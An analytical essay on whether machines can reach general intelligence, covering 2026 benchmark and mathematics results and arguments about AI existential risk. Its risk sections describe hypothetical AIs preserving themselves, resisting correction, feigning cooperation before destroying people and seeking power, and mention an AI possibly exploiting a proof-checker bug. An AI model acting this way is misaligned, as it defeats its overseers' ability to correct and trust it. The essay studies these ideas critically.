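3. Whatever one physical system can do, another that people build could in principle do too.
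4. Some machine could therefore have general intelligence.

Few of the critics would deny the second premise. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* supports it by describing how every adult developed gradually from an unfertilised egg cell, a small blob of chemistry, with no clean line between the cell and the thinking person. This makes it hard to say where anything beyond physics could have entered. An enactivist can accept all of this, but add that the developing organism was alive at every stage, starting with the egg cell.

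The conclusion covers machines in the widest sense, including artificial organisms, and even Searle accepted it in that sense. To conclude that a digital computer could have general intelligence, believers must also assume that whatever brains do to produce intelligence is computable. A process is computable if a program could calculate its results step by step, as accurately as the purpose requires.

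American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* observes that science has no definition of intelligence. This makes it hard for either side to show whether intelligence is computable, because computability is a property of precisely specified functions. People who believe machines can reach human-level intelligence can avoid defining it by asking whether a computer could simulate the brain's physical activity. The known laws of physics appear to allow such a simulation to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory, but nobody has proved that this holds for all of physics.

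Dreyfus pointed out that neurons do not work only in on-off steps, since the strength and timing of their signals vary continuously. But a digital recording can reproduce continuous sound closely enough for listeners to hear music. Neurons are also noisy, and reasoning that depended on differences much smaller than the noise would be unreliable, so a simulation probably does not need infinite precision.

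A deeper objection is that a program that copied only a brain's signals might miss part of what makes a mind. *Only what is alive can be conscious* argues that what brains do probably cannot be separated from what they are. Engineers deliberately keep software apart from hardware so that the same program can run on many computers. Brains evolved without any need for this separation, and even a single neuron constantly rebuilds itself while it sends signals.

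Whether this matters depends on what the copy is for. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated calculator gives real answers. The essay is about consciousness, which may be like the rain. A diagnosis or a proof is more like the calculator's answer, since a patient can use a correct diagnosis however the machine arrived at it. If a simulation left out a process that affected the brain's output, its answers would get worse, and engineers would have to add that process. This could be extremely hard, but it would be impossible on a computer only if the process was not computable.

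The existence proof also doesn't show how or when general AI could be built. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human brain, and a complete simulation of one might need more computing power than anyone will ever build. A person can accept every premise of the proof and still expect no general AI for centuries, or none worth its cost.

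## Whether present methods can reach general AI

People who accept that general AI is possible can still doubt that anyone knows how to build it. By 2026 the leading laboratories used much the same approach. They trained an LLM on huge amounts of text, used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever steps led to successful answers, and connected the model to tools such as search engines and programming environments. The method claim is that more work along these lines will produce general AI. Sceptics have predicted what such systems should be bad at, and those predictions can be checked against later results.

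### What AI researchers thought of scaling

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey on scaling in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. The survey received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and just over half from North America. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

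The figure reflects the views of a fairly academic group of volunteers, in a field that includes many specialities besides LLMs. It is good evidence that confidence in scaling was not the consensus of the field. It doesn't indicate how far away AGI is, because a researcher who expected AGI within five years, after one more big idea, would have had to answer "unlikely", and so would a researcher who expected it in 2300.

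### Unfamiliar problems, long chains of reasoning and the physical world

Gary Marcus argues that more data and computing power will not fix the faults of LLMs. Scaling laws describe how models have improved as they grow. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, Marcus objected to treating them as laws of nature. He compared them to Moore's Law, a long-running trend in computer chips that eventually "ran out", and thought Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had already fallen short of expectations.

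Marcus's deeper objection is that neural networks become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, a problem he says he wrote about in 1998. His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that could kill someone. He blames the design of these systems, because he thinks the mind has different parts that work in different ways, while an LLM relies on only one of them, predicting sequences. He would combine neural networks with other components, including programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

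Yann LeCun's main criticism of LLMs is that they lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. A child who sees a glass near the edge of a table knows what a push would do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a system that would predict such outcomes in outline (the glass falls and breaks) but not where every shard lands. It would then choose between actions by comparing their predicted results. He doubts that a system can learn enough about the physical world from text, because people rarely write down what everybody can see.

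LeCun has also argued in lectures that LLMs cannot be reliable over long answers because they write one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability $e$ of going wrong, and no mistake can be repaired, the probability that an answer of $n$ pieces is entirely right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an error in one piece out of a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right only about 37% of the time. But if a perfect checker examines every piece and the model gets up to three independent attempts at each, a piece fails only when all three attempts do, which happens once in a billion times. The whole answer then succeeds 99.9999% of the time. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest where nobody can check the work until it is finished.

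### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to drop every shape to the bottom or recolour the largest one. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, remembering old answers helps little.

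OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. This improvement is evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot cope with novelty. A sceptic can reply that the puzzles have a fixed format, so a developer can generate thousands of similar ones for practice. A high score may then show only that a model can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, not that it can solve new kinds of problem.

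ARC-AGI-3 makes that sort of preparation harder. Its games are interactive and have no written instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The best score in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and AGI Society notes that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that shows the model the state of the game and sends back its moves). The 62.7% came from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. The higher score came from an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state, so what the model worked out before one move was still available at the next. A model that has to start its reasoning again at each move can still solve some problems, but it solves more if it keeps its earlier reasoning.

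The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the score with the adapter shows what Astra can do in a setup that suits it. The gap between the two scores supports the sceptics on one point, since it shows how much the system depended on outside help to remember its reasoning. The gap is not evidence that the model could not handle unfamiliar games, because the adapter only preserved Astra's reasoning and did not supply solutions.

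### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function lies on a single line. If so, the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. Before an AI was involved in a proof, the problem was already a standard example of one that needed new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

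Levent Alpöge published his proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Understanding AI thinks that is probably more Lean than human beings have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Volunteers had checked four things:

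- **The statement.** The theorem has to be the real Riemann hypothesis and not an easier claim with the same name. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so Alpöge did not set his own target.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same file.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement.
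- **The logic.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check matters because Lean itself can have bugs. Its verdicts depend on a small core program, the kernel, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding mistakes in such programs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the requested proof. He had seen no AI do so unprompted, but he had just built a checker, con-leche, to remove the worry. According to the full statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), con-leche and another checker come with a mathematical proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false result. Volunteers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original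 files could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate log showing that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out "proving" a theorem by adding it as an assumption, which Lean allows. Some of his extra runs were unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but Inc. Russia reports that he completed the series by 27 November with all the main tests passed. His checks also covered a more general hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions.

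The proof's correctness is therefore about as certain as computers can make it, but the proof remains hard to understand. The Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One team reportedly cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026). As of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay does not suggest a flaw.

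### How much of the proof was Claude's

The computer checks confirm the proof but not how Alpöge and Claude found it. The public depends on Alpöge's four-page note for that account. He works for Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude, and published the day after the company's stock market debut.

Levent Alpöge says, in an account quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he chose the direction and Claude then "far outpaced" him. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected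 this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his warning that his description of them "might make zero sense".

If the account is roughly right, Claude did more than fill in details, but a specialist gave it a promising starting point. The result also followed a series of partial ones. In August Anthropic announced a smaller advance that Claude made while failing to prove the hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that no zero lies beyond 7/8 in a strip where the full hypothesis puts them all at 1/2. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating saying that OpenAI's proof combined many things that people had already "toyed with".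 His first impression was that the November proof was completely different.

Mathematicians will have to understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they can say how original its ideas are. But even if every ingredient turns out to be familiar, nobody had combined them in 167 years. A critic who still calls this imitation has to explain what a model would have to do to count as original. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng makes a different criticism, comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. That is a good reason to doubt that the proof is mathematics as people value it. But if general AI means being capable of achieving such results, her criticism doesn't bear on whether present methods can reach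 it.

### Research without an answer key

OpenAI's October release shows how a system can succeed at mathematics while failing most of the time. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 groups of results, fewer than one for every ten problems. A mathematician can discard nine failed proofs and keep the tenth, but surgeons and pilots can't work that way. Marcus's complaint about reliability therefore matters much less in fields where someone can easily tell good answers from bad ones before using them.

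In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

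Two case studies cannot establish a general failure rate, and Astra appeared two months later. People who have already answered a question in their own way may also judge other answers harshly. Still, the outcome fits the contrast with mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement, and a program could check whether an argument proved it. In an open-ended project, the researcher must decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results support an interesting conclusion, and no program can reliably grade those decisions.

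Physics falls somewhere in between. In late November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page approach to quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that other physicists were still debating it, and points out that AI cannot shorten the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on. Producing theories faster may therefore only increase the number waiting to be tested.

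### Musk, LeCun and the missing driver

The day after the Lean community's statement, Elon Musk wrote on X: "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." He was answering a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree, and El Cronista (2026) notes that he neither named the model he meant nor offered specific evidence. In his reply about driving, which NDTV quotes in full, LeCun also pointed out that Musk's companies have "billions of hours" of training data, compared with a 17-year-old's 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

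One user replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction, since a teenager who gets into a car already understands objects, distances and other people's intentions. But 17 years include only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as much. LeCun's point about learning efficiency therefore still holds, unless one also counts what evolution built into the teenager's brain.

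Another user objected that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. This is partly right. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers, and in its published comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles, the taxis had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. Waymo's own researchers took part in the study, though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But the taxis operate only in areas the company has prepared for, while a person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Oslo without anyone mapping the city first.

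The limits of driverless cars are evidence against the broad hope that a neural network will learn any skill once it has enough examples, though they do not directly show what LLMs cannot do, because driverless cars are not chatbots. They also show that Musk was wrong if superintelligence means exceeding the best humans in nearly every field. LeCun's examples do not refute the narrower claim that AI now exceeds people at some of their hardest intellectual work.

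LeCun's own approach has not yet had comparable success in robotics. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a world model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before. Learning this from so little robot data is encouraging, but it is far short of what an eight-year-old can do. The slow progress of robots is therefore stronger evidence that the problem is hard for every approach than that world models are what is missing.

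### Whether this is still the method the sceptics judged

Sceptics could say that these results came from a different method. Early LLMs learned mainly by predicting text. With reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the system's attempts at each problem, and the system learns to reason at length before answering, which takes more computing per question. Neither change simply makes the same model bigger.

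The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* describes an essay in which Marcus argued that tools such as code interpreters, which run programs the model writes, had vindicated the approach he favors, combining neural networks with symbolic software. Lean is such software, and without it nobody could have trusted 17 million lines from Claude. But tools don't explain all of AI's success in mathematics. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools, and the company said it was a general reasoning model with no special training for the contest. Tao had said a month earlier that such problems were too hard for AI under those conditions. In the Riemann work, too, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive ideas as well as the formal code.

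Either side can win this argument by choosing a convenient definition of "present methods". If every improvement counts as a new method, present methods can never reach general AI, because the term then covers only past systems, while if every addition counts as an extension, the claim that they can reach it can never be proved wrong. A fairer test would be whether the core of the system stays the same. In 2026 that core was still a large neural network that had learned first from text and then from rewards. Believers in present methods would be right if a laboratory reached general AI by adding better memory and more tools to this network, but wrong if it had to replace the network with something like LeCun's planner.

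By this rule, the sceptics' record is mixed. Respondents to the AAAI survey who doubted pure scaling may have been right, since laboratories did add other methods. But models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length were already on the market in March 2025, so a respondent could have counted them among "current approaches". LeCun cannot cite the added methods in his defence, because he was still calling LLMs a dead end for humanlike intelligence in September 2026, after Astra's release. His position depends on the remaining failures, in physical skill and efficient learning, persisting.

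Whether present methods can reach general AI depends largely on how far training with rewards can extend beyond tasks that are easy to score. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would cover much of programming and engineering. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A couple can't hold the same wedding a million times to see which seating plan works best. Developers can use ratings from people or other models, but the system may then learn to please the judge. The method could also succeed indirectly if skills learned in mathematics carry over to planning weddings, as they partly do in people. The evidence from 2026 shows enormous progress on tasks that are easy to check,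 but it is uncertain how far those skills carry over to other tasks.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the proof. Skilled forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within a 40-day window was 0.05%. Among the few people who did better, thezvi mentions Matt Schwartz, who bet in December 2024 that a proof would appear by the end of 2026 and won $200.

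The odds on betting markets of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. thezvi thought the original figure was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The Russian phrase could also mean "before 2028", which would leave barely a year, but the looser reading fits his record better, since he has put the midpoint of his forecast around 2028 for more than a decade. The report is second-hand and does not give his definition of AGI. In earlier interviews he spoke of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which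 would not require a robot that can drive.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, went further in October, telling an audience in India that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, between October 2027 and April 2028. By contrast, LeCun thinks superintelligence may not arrive in his lifetime, and the expert surveys have a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform workers at every task.

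Some of these dates are estimates of different events. Legg's date could be right even if robots still struggle with laundry by then, and software could take over most office work long before 2047 without making the surveys' estimate wrong. The surprise over the Riemann hypothesis is a strong reason to expect earlier dates for tasks that resemble proving theorems, but a much weaker reason to expect an earlier date for plumbing, where a robot has to try things in a real house and mistakes can cause flooding.

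## Whether catastrophic risk depends on general intelligence

Many believers follow the forecasts for general AI because they fear that people could permanently lose control of it. The best-known reasons for this fear come from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses about intelligence and goals. Together with a claim about what machines could become, they give an argument of roughly this form:

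1. Machines can come to exceed human general intelligence.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival (instrumental convergence).
4. Humans may therefore lose control to machines whose goals conflict with theirs.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, making paperclips, or calculating the digits of pi forever. He expects such goals to be easier to build into a machine than human values. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

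Bostrom names five means that would help with almost any final goal. For a machine that calculates pi, they would work like this:

- **Self-preservation.** A machine that someone has switched off calculates no more digits.
- **Goal preservation.** If someone gave the machine a different goal, it would stop working on pi.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning could lead to faster methods.
- **Better technology.** Improved computers produce more digits for the same energy.
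- **Resources.** More matter and energy would allow it to build more computers.

People could threaten the machine's plans, and their bodies and cities contain matter it could use. Bostrom warns that it might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, then destroy them once it expected to produce more digits that way.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says it does not address how easy it would be for engineers to give a machine any particular goal. The argument can therefore show that a disaster is possible, but estimating its likelihood also requires knowing what goals real methods of building AI tend to produce.

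### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its premises. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

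Müller and Cannon then look for one sense of "intelligence" that would work in both premises, starting with general intelligence. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless. A machine that surpassed people at nearly everything could presumably question its goals too, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to explain why those goals would stay the same.

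If intelligence is instrumental, the first premise becomes doubtful instead. A chess program is already superhuman at reaching its goal, but it is harmless because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game and realise that it cannot win if someone unplugs it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could reason this broadly would be unable to question the goal itself. In their example of a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, people who accept the standard argument expect the program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

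### Whether reflection would change a machine's goals

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He claims that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any other goal by the one it already had. A machine devoted to making paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, and so would usually keep its original one.

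Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first machine would then rewrite its goal because this would lead to more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. AlphaGo+++ could consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. But if "better" means "wins more games" to the program, it would conclude that the claim is false.

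Häggström's reply fails if three disputed claims about ethics are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Bostrom had already tried to address this possibility by arguing that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully. Even if all three claims are true, people might not be safe. Häggström points out that if pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more of it.

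Häggström has the better case on the charge of invalidity. Müller and Cannon's objection removes the danger only if they can show that a machine able to reflect on its goals would probably end up with acceptable ones. They rightly observe that people revise their goals, but some people revise them for the worse. A historian of religion may know the rules of a faith better than its followers do and feel no need to obey them. Similarly, a machine could be better than every philosopher at ethical reasoning without caring about the conclusions. The orthogonality thesis can therefore be about general intelligence and still be true.

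But Häggström's machine is an idealisation. It has a single final goal, knows exactly what that goal is, and judges everything by it. He admits to "a bit of circularity" because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. A machine trained on examples and rewards might instead have several vague, conflicting aims, as people do, and reflection could change it a great deal. This makes the single-minded paperclip maker less plausible, but it doesn't make the machine safe, because nobody could predict what goals it would develop.

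Müller and Cannon say that they could be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this danger would come from superintelligence.

### Power without a drive to dominate

LeCun objects to a different part of the argument when he denies that superhuman machines would want to dominate anyone. People compete for status and power partly because they descend from social animals that did, and a machine has no such ancestors.

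Bostrom agrees with LeCun that an artificial mind need not share the drives humans inherited from their ancestors, and writes that it need not care at all about reputation, loyalty or its own survival for their own sake. But he argues that it could still want power as a means to its other goals. He compares this to filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a "drive" to do it, but people with very different ambitions do it every year because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of whatever else they want. LeCun's objection therefore fails against this argument, known as instrumental convergence, which doesn't require machines to enjoy power or compete for rank.

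Instrumental convergence depends heavily on circumstances. An agent has reason to seek power only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Bostrom concedes that an agent that can't easily acquire resources, or that is surrounded by rivals of similar strength, may do better not to seek more resources. His most alarming predictions are about a single superintelligence with no serious opposition. For a weaker machine among many others, trade and obedience to the law might be the easiest ways to achieve its goals, as they are for most people.

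### Dangerous capabilities without general intelligence

An agent does not need every human ability to have a reason to seek power, or to do harm by seeking it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore states the risk without requiring general AI. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
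- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans, using a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their models are good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith says explicitly that a system can have advanced capability without being AGI, human-level AI or a superintelligence. It may also consist of many smaller systems working together. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

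1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
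6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, so its probability falls with each one. If each premise had a 65% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be under 8%. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65%, and in April 2021 he put the chance of all six at around 5%. By May 2022 he had raised this to over 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", so the figures are more useful for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk. LeCun, for example, could accept the first two premises and reject the third.

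None of these premises contains the word "intelligence", so Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation does not apply. Their question about reflection is still relevant, because a system that understood the consequences of gaining power might also reconsider what it wanted power for. But Carlsmith can consider that possibility when estimating how often such systems would seek power, and does not have to rule it out by definition.

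Carlsmith's argument still requires some breadth, because a system with strategic awareness has to know a good deal about people, institutions and machines, even if it excels at only a few things. He also admits that his capability condition may include systems too weak to threaten anyone. If he had to pick a more precise threshold, he would choose machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is close to some definitions of AGI, but he says the danger doesn't require that much capability. His argument therefore shows that losing control to machines doesn't logically require general AI, though it remains plausible that broader systems would be more dangerous.

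### Broad ability without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI as a whole may come to do everything people can do, and do it better, but he doubts that one agent has to do it all. In his model of comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform particular tasks, some of which involve developing new services. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection, much as a modern economy can produce both vaccines and violins although no single firm makes everything.

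His main example is machine translation. Knowledge of chemistry, sport, history and human motives helps a system translate well. Google researchers had trained a single network on 12 pairs of languages, and found that it represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. Yet the system's task ended with each sentence, and more knowledge of the world improved its translations without giving it any plans to act in the world.

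Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small goal that ends soon. A superintelligent translator with one minute and a fixed amount of computing power would gain nothing from controlling more computers next year. Bostrom had argued that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited expansion. A machine told to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32. He added the condition that the extra checking sacrifices nothing that matters to the machine's goal. Engineers who set a deadline and a limit on resources would remove the reason to continue, provided the machine's goal really included those limits.

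Several such systems could also check each other. Drexler proposes that some systems suggest answers while others, with different training and information, look for faults, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. This works only if the critics are different. If developers built them all from the same underlying model, they might all miss the same faults.

Drexler also argues that general-purpose agents would offer little that services could not. This claim has fitted the market less well. By September 2026 OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Astra for its ability to carry out long tasks on a computer, because customers want software that can handle a whole job. Carlsmith had predicted such demand, reasoning that many useful tasks benefit from planning and an understanding of the wider situation. However, these agents normally work on jobs that people give them and stop when the job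 is done, which makes them closer to a service than to a machine pursuing long-term goals of its own.

Some dangers remain even without a single agent. Drexler expects advanced services to help malicious people, enable disruptive and addictive products, and perhaps make it easier to build the dangerous kind of agent. He also thinks that a collection of services would tend to gather resources and improve its technology even if no part of it intended to, as the world economy already does, but he refuses to call this tendency a will. Under Carlsmith's more permissive definition, many simple systems can together form one agent if their combined behaviour is close enough to planning. Whether a network of services counts as an agent may therefore depend on how tightly its parts work together.

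### Collapse by accumulation

Bostrom and Carlsmith both expect the worst outcomes to come from machines that seek power. Carlsmith argues that such machines would resist efforts to correct them, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. If an AI system didn't seek power, he thinks people would probably notice and correct any harm it caused before the harm threatened humanity as a whole.

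Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any machine being superintelligent or intending it. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

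Her argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A failed power station can overload its neighbours, which then fail too, so that a small fault blacks out a whole region. Kasirzadeh applies the idea to economic, political and military institutions. She imagines the year 2040:

- Personalised propaganda and faked recordings have made it nearly impossible to hold a rational public debate.
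- Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids.
- Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them.

Each of these makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage an epidemic, and mass unemployment makes propaganda more effective. Carlsmith's point about correction is weaker when these harms occur together, because they damage the institutions that would have to correct them.

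The scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. The hardest claim to establish is that the damage would be permanent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in a few years, and Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, so she needs to explain why the last one would fail. Some of her examples also fit the accumulative hypothesis imperfectly, since a sufficiently deadly engineered pathogen could cause a sudden catastrophe in a healthy society.

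The scenario assumes AI powerful enough to replace two-fifths of all jobs and largely maintain itself, which would meet some people's definition of general AI, or come close. But the steps that matter most in her argument, such as surveillance and the loss of trust, do not require AI with human-level breadth. A sceptic who thinks general AI is centuries away could therefore accept the accumulative hypothesis in full.

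### Safety thresholds and the Hugging Face incident

AI companies that plan for severe risks also define them by particular capabilities. OpenAI grades its models on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and on 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A company can apply such thresholds without deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities because of its cyber grade, but Brockman's announcement of the AGI era two days later had no formal consequences.

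These thresholds cover only part of the danger. A test of hacking ability measures what a model could do for a criminal or on its own initiative, but a model that can hack will not necessarily do so. To assess the risk that Carlsmith describes, evaluators also have to find out whether a model plans, understands its situation and takes steps that nobody authorised. Thresholds for single models are even less suited to accumulative risk, because many models could each stay below every limit while together undermining public trust.

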